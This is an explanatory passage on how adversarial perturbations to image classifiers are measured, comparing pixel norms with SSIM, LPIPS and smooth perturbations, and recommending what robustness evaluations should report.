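Sharma and Chen printed EAD and PGD digits with the same l-infinity length of 0.8. The EAD digits look much cleaner, so they concluded that l-infinity should not be the only measure of visual distortion. The comparison supports that narrow conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about how easily an attacker can fool the network unnoticed, because the clean-looking digits come from the low-confidence setting, which failed 60% of the time. At the setting that succeeded on 94.5% of digits, the average l2 length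 was 4.2, equivalent to fully switching about 18 pixels. That is within the range of the edits that made people read a different digit in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, so some of these successes may be digits that really had changed. Sharma and Chen judged the images by eye and did not ask other people to read them.

They also retrained the network with larger l-infinity budgets. From 0.4 upwards, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on unperturbed digits, which is the score for labelling every digit a one. This is unavoidable at 0.5 and above, where an attack can turn every digit into the same grey square, but at 0.4 the training failed, since other researchers later trained networks successfully with that budget.

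### Structural similarity

If pixel norms measure the wrong thing, a tester can try to measure what people see. The oldest common alternative is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It slides a small window over both images and compares three properties in each position: the average brightness μ, the contrast (the variance σ²), and the structure, meaning how far the two patches brighten and darken at the same places (the covariance σₓᵧ). The score for one window is

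SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the index is the average over all windows.

SSIM is an average over windows, so a small but decisive change hardly lowers it. If the closing stroke of the six is a straight line eight pixels long and one wide, it touches 98 of the 484 windows of 7 by 7 pixels. The other 80% are identical in the six and the five, so the index should be about 0.8 or higher. If an attacker brightens half the background pixels, chosen at random, by 0.3, every window that held only background scores almost 0. The noisy six, which anyone can read, would therefore probably have a lower SSIM with the original than the five does.

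Sharif and colleagues found the same failure in photographs. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while the first picture and a noisy copy of it had only 0.77. Replacing an actor's face with an actress's gave 0.95, while adding noise gave 0.87. SSIM can also be too low for similar pictures. A slightly shifted and rotated picture of a horse scored 0.36 against the original, though it plainly showed the same horse.

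Sharif and colleagues point out that combining measures doesn't automatically fix their flaws. A tester who accepts only images that are close in both l2 and SSIM still rejects the shifted horse, while one who accepts images that are close in either still accepts the two animals.

### Distances learned from human judgements

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a trained neural network's responses to two images instead of comparing their raw pixels. Both images go through the network, and the responses of several layers are recorded at every location. These responses are rescaled to a common length, and their squared differences are weighted and added up. The weights come from people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like the original. Identical images score 0. Early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to parts of objects, so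 LPIPS can give noise in grass a lower score than the same noise in the sky, which no pixel norm can do.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm in the attacker's problem with a learned distance of this kind. There is no simple formula for projecting an image back into such a budget, so one of their attacks adds a penalty to the loss that grows when the distance exceeds the limit. They then trained networks on the resulting images. In their study with human viewers, the learned distance correlated well with how perceptible people found various attacks. The networks also resisted attacks that were not used in training. Against the union of five attack types, they were more than twice as accurate as the next best model.

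This is the best evidence that a perceptual distance can help a defender, but it doesn't remove the problem of labels. The study concerned how perceptible a change is, and a missing stroke can affect an image's correct label more than its visibility suggests. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, which an attacker can try to fool. A guarantee in LPIPS is harder to interpret than one in pixels, because the set of images within a given distance depends on which network computes the distance.

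### Perturbations shaped by the image

An attacker can also keep a pixel norm and control where the changes go. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, made the perturbation follow the texture of the picture. They link each pixel to its neighbours, with a strong link where two neighbours have similar colours and a weak one where they differ. At every step of the attack they look for a perturbation r that stays close to the unrestricted one, z, but varies little across strong links. Leaving out a scaling factor, r minimises

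(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α)‖r − z‖²,

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of a link and α sets how much smoothness counts. In a clear sky all the links are strong, so neighbouring pixels have to change together and no grain appears. In fur or gravel the links are weak and the perturbation may be noisy. It can also jump at the outline of an object. The noise therefore ends up where masking hides it best.

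Zhang and colleagues report that their attack succeeds as often as Carlini and Wagner's, with less distortion. Their extra constraint can't make the smallest successful perturbation any smaller, so the search without it must have been missing smaller ones.

One test of visibility uses a program that exaggerates irregularities in a single image, without access to the original. It exposed the patterns left by several popular attacks but not those left by the smooth attack. The test is stricter than a glance at the picture, but the attack optimises the same smoothness that the test checks for. A perturbation that follows an object's outlines could also fade the whole object evenly, so smoothness doesn't guarantee that people will still name the object.

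### A budget for each image

Since some digits are easier to convert than others, Sharif and colleagues suggest giving each image its own budget. They add that this requires an automatic method, because otherwise a person would have to inspect every image.

In principle, the budget should stay below half the distance to the nearest picture that people would name differently, which means below 1.41 in l2 for the invented six. In practice, nobody knows which picture that is. The distance to the nearest training image of another class is easy to compute but too large, because many of the differences between two digits don't affect their names. A tester could take the smallest label-changing edit found by a search or by a person with an image editor, and set the budget well below half its length. A better search might find a smaller edit, which would lower the budget further.

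### Perceptual measures beside a norm budget

Some researchers now keep the l-infinity budget and report a perceptual measure beside it. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, published 216,000 attacked images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They give these averages for the attacked images and their originals:

| l-infinity budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
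| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

They rightly decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low. At 8/255 the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so the same budget distorts some pictures far more than others. The SSIM of 0.85 is also lower than the 0.89 that Sharif and colleagues measured between pictures of two different animals.

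As a control, Eddoubi and colleagues tested random noise within the same l-infinity limits. The noise reduced the detectors' performance by 10% to 16%, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so the detectors were reacting to the attack's pattern and not just to a degraded picture. The detection task also avoids one difficulty with classifying digits and animals, because no perturbation can change whether a picture came from an image generator.

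### The dispute over pixel norms

Defenders of pixel norms can acknowledge all these failures and still prefer norms to other measures. Anyone can compute an l2 length and get the same number, which makes public rankings such as RobustBench possible. Norms also make it possible to prove that a classifier is robust. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 3, and each unit of l2 length can reduce that lead by at most 2. Then no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the answer, even if it comes from an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

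Yan and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to several norms by converting each budget into the longest l2 length it allows. For CIFAR-10, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of up to 1.74. For an l1 budget of 12, their general inequality gives a limit of 12, but no pixel value can change by more than 1, which lowers the limit to √12, or about 3.5. They say their bound is not a tight certificate. Nobody has a comparably simple way to prove robustness to every change that people would see as leaving the image similar.

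The critics' main objection is that real attackers are seldom limited to small changes, as Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an upload filter can crop it, tint it or write across it, and can also start with a different picture. Viewers don't have the original for comparison, so nothing forces the attacker to stay within 8/255.

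Visibility matters in some settings. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a disguised traveller at an airport, whom staff can stop if they notice the disguise. But even there, the disguise only has to avoid looking suspicious, which an l-infinity length doesn't measure.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we treat a norm budget as a test of the model rather than a description of the attacker. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails at 8/255 is insecure wherever someone can run such an attack. Passing the test is poor evidence of security, because the model may still fail under another norm, a rotation or an ordinary crop, and because a budget that is too large can reward it for ignoring real changes.

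### What to report

A robustness figure needs enough detail for a reader to work out which changes it covers:

- **Norm and budget.** These include the scale of the pixel values, the image size, and whether a colour pixel counts as one value or three. If the claim is about robustness in general, the union accuracy over several norms belongs beside the single-norm figure.
- **The attacks.** At least one should work without gradients, since hidden gradients have made several models look stronger than they were. Random noise of the same length is a cheap control. When Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures, they also saved each attacked image in ordinary 8-bit form and checked it again. This excludes attacks that depend on changes too fine to store.
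- **The features at stake.** Next to the budget belongs the length of a change that would erase a small but decisive feature, such as 2.83 in l2 or 1 in l-infinity for the six's closing stroke. A reader can then see whether the budget allows it.
- **A check with people.** Viewers who haven't seen the originals should name a random sample of the attacked images, and others should name the unaltered versions, because some pictures are unclear from the start.

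The sample has to include images that the model classified "correctly" after the attack, because some of them may be invariance examples. It can be small. If viewers label 100 randomly chosen images and find that none of the labels has changed, the true share of changed labels is unlikely to be above 3%. A claim that the perturbations are invisible needs a separate test, in which people try to pick out the attacked images from a mix with clean ones.
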